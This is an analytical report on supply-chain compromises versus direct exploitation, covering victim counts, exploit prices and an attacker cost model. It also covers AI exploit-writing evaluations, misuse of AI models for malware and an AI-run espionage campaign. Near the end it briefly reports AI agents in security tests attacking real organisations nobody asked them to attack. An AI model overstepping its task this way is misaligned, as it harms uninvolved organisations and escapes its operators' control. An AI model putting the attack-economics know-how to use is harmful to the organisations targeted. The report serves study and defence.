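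The evidence that criminals used AI to write their code is weaker. RBC-Ukraine reports that a hacker linked to TeamPCP used AI to make an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication through a previously unknown flaw. Google obtained the exploit and found that it worked. But it was made for direct break-ins, so it doesn't show that AI wrote the worm.

On ramimac.me, McCarthy rejects the widely repeated claim that hackerbot-claw, a bot that scans GitHub for vulnerable projects, compromised Trivy. McCarthy cites Aqua's finding that the bot behaved differently from the intruder. In the TeamPCP campaign, people seem to have chosen the targets and run the operation.

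Attackers have often compromised AI software, including LiteLLM, MemTensor, Tensorlake and Agent Framework. They may have singled it out because its users hold valuable keys. But AI software is also new and growing fast, so some of these cases would have occurred even if attackers had picked packages only for their popularity.

AI agents may also increase the number of victims. Bloom Security estimates that they install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them. The estimate is based on a few dozen organisations, and Bloom sells protection against such risks. Nobody has shown that agents installed a large share of the infected packages.

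### Why criminals took this route

TeamPCP also attacked targets directly. An analysis that McCarthy lists attributes to the group a campaign that exploited a flaw in Next.js, a tool for building websites, and made 59,000 compromises in 33 hours. That is far more machines than the number of organisations police connect with its package attacks. If the group had only wanted to compromise as many machines as possible, it would have had little reason to attack suppliers.

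TeamPCP may have turned to supply-chain compromise because developers' machines and build servers gave it better credentials. A web server may hold the keys to one company's database, but a developer's publishing key offers a way to reach everyone who uses that developer's software, and one theft can supply the credentials for the next. TeamPCP's move from Trivy to other tools fits this explanation, but it also fits a less deliberate one, in which website owners fixed the Next.js flaw, the exploit lost its value, and someone in a loose community happened to find the mistake in Trivy's workflow. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

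Attackers often got in with little effort. The Trivy attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow, the Axios attackers had a stolen key, and Checkmarx's intruders returned using credentials that still worked after the clean-up. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes an even easier route. Until npm's owner, GitHub, fixed the flaw, an attacker could take over any of more than 1,500 packages by registering a repository name that the maintainer had abandoned. Nobody knows whether anyone did. As with the incident-response figures, though, nobody has counted the failed attempts.

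Criminals can also tolerate being caught quickly. A developer raised the alarm about ChainDrop 43 minutes after the first infected release. Detection that fast would have ruined the SolarWinds operation, because the intruders needed months inside their victims' networks. But a few minutes of exposure may be enough to steal a key, which the thief can use until the owner replaces it, even after the registry deletes the package.

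Criminals who care less about speed can still choose stealth. Arghire's *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (2026) describes MALFEX, a set of eight malicious npm packages that one operation has published since August 2023. The packages don't spread by themselves. Clubic's *MALFEX* reports that one package accounts for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads, and three of the eight were still on npm when researchers last checked.

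These attackers have little need to choose victims before the attack, since any developer's keys may be worth selling. They sort victims afterwards by testing which credentials work and what they give access to. The ChainDrop worm, however, carried an encrypted list of repositories to treat differently from the rest, which suggests that its author had at least a few targets in mind.

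## Reach compared: one compromised supplier and one exploited product

Tampered CCleaner updates put attackers' code on more than 1.6 million PCs. People often cite such reach to explain why attackers target suppliers, but a flaw in a widely used product can also let attackers into thousands of networks at once. Published figures for the two routes often count different things.

Exposure figures for an exploit count the copies of the vulnerable product reachable over the internet, while those for a supplier compromise count the customers who received the tampered software. Smaller figures count infected systems, or only the organisations where the attacker went on to act. Comparing SolarWinds' 18,000 downloads with the confirmed victims of an exploit would set customers who were exposed against organisations where the attacker acted.

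### Exchange and MOVEit

In early 2021 a Chinese group used zero-days to break into Microsoft Exchange mail servers. Microsoft released fixes on 2 March, when about 400,000 Exchange servers were reachable from the internet. Krebs on Security reported that week, citing unnamed sources, that intruders had hacked at least 30,000 American organisations. The intruders had left a web shell, a small script that lets them return and run commands, in many of these organisations. It is much less certain how many they returned to.

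In late May 2023 the extortion group Cl0p exploited a zero-day in MOVEit, a program that companies use to transfer files. About 2,500 MOVEit servers were reachable from the internet, but the security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations. There were more victims than servers because payroll firms and other service providers used MOVEit to handle their clients' files, so one break-in could expose many clients. Emsisoft relied on breach notices, company filings and Cl0p's own list of victims, so its total includes organisations whose own networks the attackers never entered.

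### The exploit campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The firmest count of compromised systems for 2025 is for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally* reports that the Dutch company Eye Security examined 27,000 SharePoint servers between 18 and 23 July. It found 396 compromised systems, or 1.5%, belonging to at least 145 organisations in 41 countries. Governments accounted for 30% of the infections, and Eye Security thought the attackers had picked organisations of intelligence value.

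The other two flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP and Oracle. Mandiant gives no victim total for either, but the Oracle E-Business Suite campaign had more than 100 victims. Mandiant attributes that campaign to a suspected cluster of FIN11, a criminal group that extorts companies under the Cl0p name. In the SAP NetWeaver cases, the intruders only set up a way back in and looked around.

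The exploit campaign that infected the most systems in 2026 appears to be the one against cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies use to manage websites. About 1.5 million copies were reachable from the internet, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 40,000 Servers Compromised in Ongoing cPanel Exploitation*. Techzine's *cpanel vulnerability leads to massive hacks* reports more than 550,000 potentially vulnerable servers.

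Shadowserver (2026), a non-profit that monitors attacks across the internet, reported at least 44,000 addresses as "likely compromised" on 30 April. It inferred this from a spike in cPanel machines attacking its honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks. The method misses infected servers that don't attack its honeypots. The number fell to about 2,000 within days, but some servers may have stopped scanning without being cleaned.

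Help Net Security's *Multiple threat actors actively exploit cPanel vulnerability (CVE-2026-41940)* gives more direct evidence of damage, reporting that 7,135 cPanel servers were openly displaying files that ransomware had encrypted. One such server can host websites for many organisations, so the number of owners affected is unknown.

The September campaign against Citrix NetScaler, an appliance that controls who may enter a company's network, is harder to measure. Help Net Security's *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)* (2026) cites a count of about 42,000 exposed machines. Whittaker's *Assume compromise* (2026) gives at least 21,000 two days later, on 1 October. Some owners, including Dutch hospitals, had unplugged their NetScalers in the meantime, but the two counts probably also used different methods.

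Mandiant knew of dozens of NetScaler victims, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont was tracking more than 100. He noted that each had its own web shell, which nobody could find by scanning from outside. The true number of infected systems could be much higher.

Most exploited flaws yield far less. Help Net Security's *Attacker compromised nearly 1000 Zyxel switches since August (CVE-2026-7273)* (2026) describes an attacker who took data from 996 network switches, mostly the kind used in small offices, schools and shops. The same attacker, or a related one, had breached the WordPress sites of 49 organisations earlier in the year.

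Even a flaw in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites, had led to few confirmed break-ins two weeks after its disclosure in October 2026. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* lists 24 hacked firewalls. It explains that an exploit built for one PHP system rarely works on another because memory layout differs between them. A tampered update is easier to spread because customers install it on systems it was built for.

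### Salesloft Drift: many victims and no altered software

In August 2025 the group UNC6395 stole data from many companies through Drift, a sales chat agent from the firm Salesloft, without exploiting the companies' own systems or tampering with any product they installed. The companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and Drift logged in with stored tokens. According to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruders access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. They then used a script to copy each organisation's data.

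Google told CyberScoop that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both could be true, because 700 is a small part of Salesforce's customer base and Google had not confirmed a theft at all 700. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from 8 to at least 18 August, and later found that the intruders had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts. The intruders searched the stolen records for keys to other services, but when the thefts became public Mandiant had not seen anyone use those keys.

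Another group, UNC6040, went after the same kind of data by phoning employees and persuading them to authorise a malicious application. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* puts its victims at over 90 organisations, and Mandiant describes a campaign lasting through the first half of 2025. UNC6040 had to fool someone at each company, while UNC6395 had to break into only one supplier and then copied the data in about ten days.

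Stolen logins can expose even more systems without involving a supplier. CISA (2026) warned in June 2026 that credentials had leaked for about 74,000 Fortinet firewalls and VPN gateways, though intruders may have entered only some of them.

### The counts side by side

The table also includes the November 2026 compromise of Optimizely, a supplier whose service companies use to test different versions of their web pages. *Хакеры заразили сайты Zoom, IKEA, CNN и ещё 175 компаний*, a Russian-language report from the-geek.ru, describes how attackers exploited a flaw in the service to put malicious scripts on the websites of 178 organisations. The scripts could steal visitors' card details and redirect their cryptocurrency payments. By 16 November the attackers had received only about $7,040 in their wallets, though nobody knew how many card numbers they had stolen.

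A dash means that the investigators cited here and in earlier sections gave no usable figure.

| Operation | Route | Systems exposed | Systems infected | Organisations where the attacker acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | Exploit | About 400,000 servers | At least 30,000 US organisations | – |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Exploit | About 2,500 servers | – | More than 2,700 lost data, many through a provider |
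| SharePoint, 2025 | Exploit | 27,000 servers examined | 396 systems at 145 or more organisations | – |
| SAP NetWeaver, 2025 | Exploit | – | – | – |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Exploit | – | – | More than 100 |
| cPanel, 2026 | Exploit | 550,000 to 1.5 million servers | About 44,000 addresses | 7,135 servers with encrypted files, owners not counted |
| NetScaler, 2026 | Exploit | 21,000 to 42,000 devices | More than 100 organisations | – |
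| CCleaner, 2017 | Supplier | 2.27 million downloads | 1,646,536 PCs | 40 PCs, organisations not fully counted |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Supplier | Up to 18,000 customers | – | About 109 |
| 3CX, 2023 | Supplier | At most 600,000 customers | – | A handful |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | Supplier | – | – | At least 14 |
| Optimizely, 2026 | Supplier | – | Websites of 178 organisations | – |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Third party | More than 700 organisations | No software altered | – |

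The supply-chain attack through CCleaner infected about 37 times as many machines as the estimate for cPanel, the directly exploited product, although most of the machines infected through CCleaner were probably home PCs.

The order reverses for organisations. SolarWinds infected at most the 18,000 customers who downloaded the update, while at least 30,000 organisations were reportedly infected through Exchange in the United States alone. MOVEit also has about 25 times as many organisations in the last column as SolarWinds. Much of that gap comes from the attackers' aims, since Cl0p could extort every organisation whose data it stole, while the SolarWinds intruders spied on a chosen few.

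However, the exploit figures overstate what one attacker gained, because they often combine the victims of several. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the fix, and Mandiant tracked six more afterwards. For SharePoint, Mandiant counted at least two groups before the fix and three after. If five groups had divided the 145 SharePoint victims equally, each would have had 29. Only one group used the SolarWinds backdoor. MOVEit is a fairer comparison because Cl0p was behind the known mass theft, and it still comes out well ahead on organisations affected.

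These are also some of the best-known cases of each kind. The Notepad++ attackers are known to have infected about a dozen machines, a similarly small number to the 24 firewalls in the PHP case. The record supports the claim that a supplier compromise can reach more computers than any known exploit campaign here, but not that suppliers generally give access to more organisations.

### Servers at the edge and machines inside

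Exploiting a system exposed to the internet sometimes gives attackers a very good starting point. Help Net Security's *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)* (2026) explains that the NetScaler flaw gave intruders full control of the appliance, from which they could route traffic into the company's internal network. They still had to find and break into the machines behind it.

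A tampered update, by contrast, can start on those machines, with whatever privileges the software normally has.

Which route gives better access therefore depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants the files on a MOVEit server only needs to reach that server, and compromising an update to some other product would only add steps. A compromised update is often a more direct way into an engineer's laptop.

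### Rivals, fixes and clean-up

Once an exploit becomes public, its first user can expect other attackers to use it too. Sensors run by the security company Lupovis recorded attempts against NetScaler within minutes of researchers releasing code that demonstrated the flaw. Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* describes at least two kinds of attack on cPanel at the same time, one that enlisted servers in a botnet and another that encrypted their files. A spy quietly using one of those servers could have lost it to a ransomware crew, whose ransom note would also have brought in investigators.

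A backdoor in an update is normally harder for rivals to use. The one in NetSarang's software, for example, stayed locked unless its operators sent a key. The worms were less exclusive, because Shai-Hulud posted stolen credentials in public repositories where anyone could collect them.

As with a tampered update, defenders could stop the Drift thefts from one place, and the thefts ended once Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. When a product is exploited, thousands of organizations must each decide to install the fix. Two days after Citrix confirmed the NetScaler attacks, Beaumont estimated that fewer than 10% of exposed machines had the fix. Installing it didn't remove intruders who were already inside.

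### Time before discovery

The SolarWinds backdoor was in customers' networks for about nine months before FireEye found it, longer than any of the exploits here are known to have gone unnoticed. The first known attacks on Exchange came 58 days before Microsoft's fixes. The gap was at least three weeks for NetScaler and about four days for MOVEit. webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) bases its figure for cPanel on one hosting company, whose chief executive said it had seen attempts from 23 February.

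Supplier compromises don't always last longer. A developer raised the alarm about ChainDrop after 43 minutes, and Salesloft issued its first alert 11 days after the Drift thefts began. How long attackers stay hidden seems to depend at least as much on what they do with their access as on how they got it. ChainDrop publicly republished hundreds of packages and MOVEit's attackers copied data in bulk, while the SolarWinds intruders built their backdoor to avoid detection.

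Scanning the internet carries an extra risk of discovery because some of the systems that answer are honeypots. The monitoring company GreyNoise caught somebody trying a NetScaler zero-day on one of its honeypots on 24 September, three days before Citrix confirmed the flaw. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaw four days before its disclosure. Honeypots are much less likely to receive a tampered update, because it goes only to the supplier's customers, though a customer with a good security team may detect it.

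All these periods are minimums. Mandiant's estimate of when the NetScaler attacks began could move earlier as investigators find more victims. CISA also asked organisations that suspected a break-in to save evidence before installing the fix, because installing it can erase traces of the intruder.

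## What each route costs the attacker

Attackers may exploit vulnerabilities more often than they compromise suppliers because exploitation costs less. Exploits are bought and sold, and some of the prices are public. Supplier compromises have no published prices, so outsiders can only estimate their cost from how long known operations took and how they began.

### The price of a zero-day

Exploit brokers buy zero-days from the people who find them and resell them to governments and other clients. *Edge Under Siege*, by Trend Micro's business arm TrendAI, reproduces the offers of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, as of early 2026.

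| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by its user | $5–7 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
| Apache, Microsoft IIS or WordPress | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange, SharePoint or SAP | $250,000 |
| Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix or SonicWall appliances | $100,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear home routers | $50,000 |

Flaws in the appliances at the edge of company networks, which intruders repeatedly exploit, are near the bottom of the price range. TrendAI argues that these flaws are underpriced for the access they give. It compares Crowdfense's offers with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest it runs, where the manufacturer learns of the flaw and can fix it. Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times the prize for a phone exploit but, by TrendAI's estimate, only two to five times the prize for a home router exploit. The router range is too narrow, because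 the prizes started at $3,000 and a $50,000 offer is nearly 17 times that. The low price of edge flaws may also just mean that they are easy to find, since a seller can't charge much for a flaw that several other people could soon supply.

These are offers, and outsiders don't know how many sales they led to. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks price evidence by reliability and puts brokers' lists sixth, below a single newspaper's report from anonymous sources. Its better-supported prices mostly concern phones and spyware rather than ways into company networks. They include the $900,000 that the FBI reportedly paid the security firm Azimuth to open the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone, and a €960,000 invoice from the spyware maker Hacking Team to Sudan.

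Brokers' price lists also go out of date, and they are partly advertising. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered $20 million for phone exploits. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive thought that two other brokers, Crowdfense and Zerodium, were probably paying more than their public lists showed. The next year Crowdfense announced payouts of up to $9 million, compared with a top offer of $3 million in 2019, according to Security Affairs. The threefold rise may reflect a real increase in prices, or the old list may have been out of date for years.

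Exploit users pay more than brokers do. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) report that one vulnerability-research firm charged three to five times Zerodium's published prices. If that ratio still held, an exploit that Crowdfense buys for $100,000 would cost its user $300,000 to $500,000.

### How long exploits take and how long they last

RAND had unusually good access to a private collection of exploits. Ablon's slides for her conference talk *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* describe 207 exploits and their vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, all from one research group that RAND used as a stand-in for a state. Threatpost reports that the median exploit took 22 days to develop. About 71% took a month or less, and 10% took more than 90 days.

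Most of Crowdfense's offers are far higher than three weeks of a skilled person's pay. RAND attributes the difference partly to demand and scarcity, and partly to other costs, such as test equipment and keeping the exploit working on several versions of a product.

The vulnerabilities lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, others found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's stock. An attacker with a similar stock could spread the cost of each exploit over several operations and wait for a good moment to use it. But the data end in 2016, and Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections. A group that uses its exploits sparingly will also keep them longer than one that uses them against thousands of servers.

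A separate RAND study found that flaws in corporate IT infrastructure survived for an average of 1,115 days, longer than those in other kinds of software. RAND took this as a sign that exploits for such software cost less to develop. The finding is consistent with the low prices for edge-appliance exploits, though a flaw's lifespan is an indirect measure of an exploit's cost.

### Who uses zero-days

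Google counted 90 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited as zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 and down from 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). Business products accounted for 43 of the 90, including 21 in security and networking equipment. Google counted each flaw separately, so a phone attack that needs three flaws adds three to the total. The total also covers only detected attacks, and Charrier and colleagues think it particularly understates attacks on edge devices.

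Google could link 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to a type of user. Commercial spyware vendors and their customers accounted for 18, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Chinese espionage groups used at least ten and criminals nine. A government that buys from a spyware vendor can use zero-days without employing anyone who can find them, so the skill needed for direct exploitation is partly for sale. There is no known equivalent market for tampered updates.

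Google attributed no zero-days to North Korean groups in 2025, down from five in 2024. The North Korean attack on the npm package Axios in March 2026 needed only a stolen publishing key. Those groups may have found publishing keys easier to get than zero-days, but one year without an attributed zero-day could also mean that nobody detected the ones they used.

### Flaws that everyone knows about

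An attacker who waits for the vendor to publish a fix can often avoid paying for an exploit. The fix shows where the flaw was, and security researchers often publish working code to demonstrate it. For a while, most organisations are still vulnerable. In Verizon's 2026 data, 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

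Verizon blames the growing number of flaws organisations must deal with. Its figures measure how long organisations took to fix every affected machine, so an organisation may have protected its most exposed servers well before day 43. Even so, an attacker who has working code ten days after a fix comes out can expect to find vulnerable targets for several weeks.

This near-zero entry cost helps most when the attacker doesn't mind which organisations are breached. A spy who needs access to one ministry gains nothing from thousands of other organisations being slow to patch if that ministry patched its servers within a week.

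### What compromising a supplier has cost

The SolarWinds intruders worked for at least 14 months before they gained access to any customer, and the CCleaner attackers spent about five months inside Piriform.

The longest known preparation was for the attack on XZ Utils, a small open-source compression tool included in most versions of Linux. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to the project's one maintainer. Other accounts, probably belonging to the same operation, complained that the maintainer was too slow, and he gradually shared control with Jia Tan. In February 2024, about 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. It would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely.

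Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the first tampered release. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test editions of Linux and few production servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

The XZ Utils operation may have been cheap. One developer working half-time for 28 months, at a full-time rate of $10,000 a month, would cost $140,000, less than Crowdfense offers for a single Exchange exploit. The attacker's larger problems were the two years of waiting and the risk that one curious engineer could make all the work worthless, as Freund did. XZ Utils is also a biased example, because a similar operation that succeeded might still be secret.

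At the other extreme, the attackers behind Axios and ChainDrop each started with one maintainer's credentials. Outsiders don't know what it took to get those credentials, but the attackers didn't need a zero-day or a long stay inside a company. The resources needed for the supplier route therefore vary enormously, and almost no actual operation would be close to the average.

Attackers can also benefit from breaking into a supplier without tampering with its products. In the BRICKSTORM intrusions of 2025, which Charrier and colleagues attribute to Chinese spies, the attackers went after technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which they could search for zero-days in the companies' products. No victim is known to have been hacked with a flaw found this way, but if the method works, part of the cost of breaking into a supplier should count as spending on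 direct exploitation.

### A simple model

Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, describes a vulnerability's value as the payoff a particular buyer expects from it, minus the costs of finding it, maintaining it, being exposed and losing it over time. The same costs can be compared across routes by dividing them by the number of victims the attacker wanted:

cost per wanted victim = (entry cost + holding cost + expected loss if exposed) ÷ (reach × share wanted × chance of staying hidden until use)

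Entry cost is what the attacker spends to get the exploit or get into the supplier. Holding cost covers the people and servers needed from then until the attacker has what it wants. Expected loss is the chance of exposure before that point, multiplied by the damage exposure would do through lost tools, lost access and political trouble. The share wanted is the fraction of reachable victims that the attacker has a use for.

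All the inputs in the next table are invented. The spy agency's zero-day costs three times what Crowdfense offers for an edge appliance exploit. The agency's holding cost for the supplier route is roughly the cost of 14 people for 14 months at $10,000 a month each.

| | Spy agency, tampered update | Spy agency, zero-day | Credential thief, stolen publishing key | Credential thief, n-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
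| Entry cost | $500,000 | $300,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Holding cost | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Loss if exposed | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Chance of staying hidden until use | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expected loss | $1,500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Reach | 10,000 organisations | 5,000 organisations | 2,000 machines | 3,000 servers |
| Share wanted | 1% | 1% | 50% | 5% |
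| Average number of wanted victims | 70 | 25 | 500 | 75 |
| **Cost per wanted victim** | **about $57,000** | **$40,000** | **$14** | **$80** |

With these inputs the zero-day is cheaper for the spy agency, but the result is easy to reverse. If just over 1.4% of the supplier's customers were of interest instead of 1%, the two routes would cost the same, and above that the supplier would be cheaper. If the chance of using the zero-day unnoticed fell from 50% to 30%, its cost per wanted victim would double to $80,000. A spy agency should therefore favour suppliers with an unusually high share of customers it is interested in, such as SolarWinds.

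Suppose the agency wants only five particular organisations. If all five are customers of the supplier, the tampered update costs about $1.1 million for each one the agency can expect to compromise. If all five use the same vulnerable appliance, the agency can use its zero-day on them alone, which should attract less notice. Assuming the chance of staying hidden is then 90% and the holding cost falls to $100,000, the cost is about $111,000 each. However, the zero-day is useless if the agency can't find the targets on the internet, as may have been the case for the ASUS attackers.

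The thief's choice depends mostly on what share of the machines hold keys worth stealing, which is why the supplier route costs less per useful victim in the table. The n-day matches it once about 29% of the servers hold useful keys. The n-day also costs less if it compromises enough servers. TeamPCP's campaign against Next.js reportedly made 59,000 compromises, and at that scale the n-day would cost about $4 per useful victim, even if only 5% of the servers held useful keys.

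The model treats the chance of staying hidden as fixed, although it falls with every victim the attacker works inside. If each victim again has a 1% chance of noticing, and one alarm ends the operation with nothing gained, an attacker that pursues N victims succeeds with N × 0.99ᴺ of them on average. That is 27 for 40 victims, 37 for 100, and 27 again for 200. Past about 100 victims, pursuing more lowers the expected number of successes, so the attacker is worse off even if staff cost nothing. The SolarWinds intruders stopped at about 109 organisations, which is close to 100 only by coincidence, because the 1% is invented.

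Cost per victim leaves out other factors that matter to the attacker. The model assigns no cost to delay, though a ministry's secrets may be worth more this month than next year. In the model, a 70% chance of 100 victims also equals a certain 70, though an agency with an urgent need might pay extra for certainty. An agency that already employs exploit developers may regard the next zero-day as almost free.

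### What AI has done to the cost of exploits

In April 2026 Anthropic published costs for vulnerability research by its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes about a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Together the runs cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, the worst of which would let an attacker crash machines over the network. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000.

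Those sums paid for finding flaws. Ellis points out that a defect, a partial exploit, a complete chain of exploits and access to a victim have different prices. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took under a day and less than $2,000 to turn publicly known Linux flaws into a complete exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine. They had given the model 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded.

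That exploit would not by itself get an intruder into a network, because it needs an account on the machine first. A result on FreeBSD, another operating system, is more relevant to break-ins. After several hours of searching, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that takes over a server from the internet, with no human help after the first request. Several thousand scans of Linux turned up flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model produced no working remote exploit. Anthropic also had reason to publish its most striking results, and its cost figures leave out the specialists who checked the findings.

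Independent benchmarks support the broad claim, though Anthropic tested its own models on them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws from academic researchers. With two hours per flaw and some security protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17%) in the intended way, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to be widely available within six to 12 months of May 2026, after which building exploits would take much less expertise.

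Britain's AI Security Institute has measured the cost of AI models' attempts at hacking tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so hard tasks become expensive quickly.

AISI also tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six of ten. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites AISI's figure of about $80 for the best attempt by Opus 4.6, which completed 22 steps in around ten hours. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token. If its attempts used the same number of tokens, each would cost about $400. Each complete success would then cost roughly $1,300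 at a rate of three in ten, or $670 at six in ten.

### Whether cheaper exploits favour the direct route

If AI cut the cost of the spy agency's zero-day from $300,000 to $20,000, the upper limit on the cost of the OpenBSD search, the cost per wanted victim would fall from $40,000 to $28,800, because holding costs and the risk of exposure would stay the same. If the cost of getting into the supplier fell by the same proportion, the tampered update's cost per wanted victim would fall only from about $57,000 to $50,000. Cheaper exploits alone therefore help the direct route more.

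If AI also did much of the patient work inside networks and cut holding costs by three-quarters on both routes, the supplier route would cost about $29,000 and the zero-day about $23,000. The supplier route would gain more because most of its cost is time spent inside a company. AISI's network test is some evidence that models can do such work, but finishing a 32-step exercise doesn't show that a model can go unnoticed for 14 months.

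Defenders have the same tools, which could shorten the life of a zero-day. Anthropic reports that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Microsoft expects its batches of fixes to keep growing. If faster discovery cut the agency's chance of using its $20,000 zero-day unnoticed from 50% to 35%, the cost per wanted victim would rise to nearly $50,000, above the original $40,000. More fixes would also give other attackers more n-days to use against organisations that already take a median of 43 days to install them.

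Nobody has published a comparable cost for an AI-assisted supplier compromise, but AI could help with parts of one. Jia Tan spent two years writing useful contributions to XZ Utils, and a model could now write many of them, for several projects at once. Maintainers would still need time to trust a newcomer, and many may have become more suspicious since that attack. AI would save little for an attacker who already has a maintainer's password.

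AI may also reduce the value of stealing source code. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview programs without their source code, and it reconstructed plausible source code and found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. An attacker who can do this has less reason to break into a software company to steal its code.

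## Which routes AI-assisted attackers and AI agents have taken

If AI makes exploits much easier to develop, attackers who use it should favour direct break-ins. Evidence of what these attackers have done comes mainly from AI developers, who can see what people asked their models for. Since July 2026, developers and testing institutes have also described attacks by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. The agents were taking security tests, and nobody had asked them to attack the real organisations they reached.

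### What banned users asked for

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only banned accounts with enough detail to show what the user was doing. They summarised each account's activity and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK techniques, which produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

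Most of these people wanted help with preparation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of them (67.3%) used its models to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used them for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to another inside a network.

Guru and colleagues' text gives no share for supply-chain compromise or for exploiting public-facing systems. Mandiant's investigators tagged those techniques in 1.5% and 27.7% of their 2025 cases, respectively. Shares from Guru and colleagues' study would measure something different, because it records requests for help, not successful break-ins. Malware is useful on every route, whether the attacker plans to put it in an npm package or on a hacked server, but someone with a stolen publishing key may not need a model's help to use it. The sample also leaves out users Anthropic didn't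 catch and users of other companies' models.

The study contains one hint about entry routes. Requests involving phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year, while requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from getting into networks to working inside them. Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle and say the balance between early and late stages of an attack stayed stable all year. Their reading seems safer for changes this small.

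### GTG-1002 and later campaigns

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and labels GTG-1002. The operators targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and Claude Code did 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

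The attackers directly compromised government and critical-infrastructure organisations in several countries. They ran Claude Code on a machine set up for penetration testing and connected it to open-source hacking tools. The agent looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, exploited them and stole credentials, with people stepping in at a few key moments.

GTG-1002 is weak evidence that the model favoured direct exploitation, because the operators had largely chosen the route beforehand. Penetration-testing tools are mostly used to find and exploit weaknesses in the target's own systems. To reach 30 organisations in four industries through a supply-chain compromise, the attacker would also have needed access to a supplier that many of them shared, and might not have had it.

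Anthropic's next large threat report, from September 2026, describes individuals who did work that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports break-ins that took two to three hours and single operators who handled dozens of victims at once. Two people whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in Hunan, China, used groups of agents against about fifty organisations and took citizens' records from a South-East Asian government agency.

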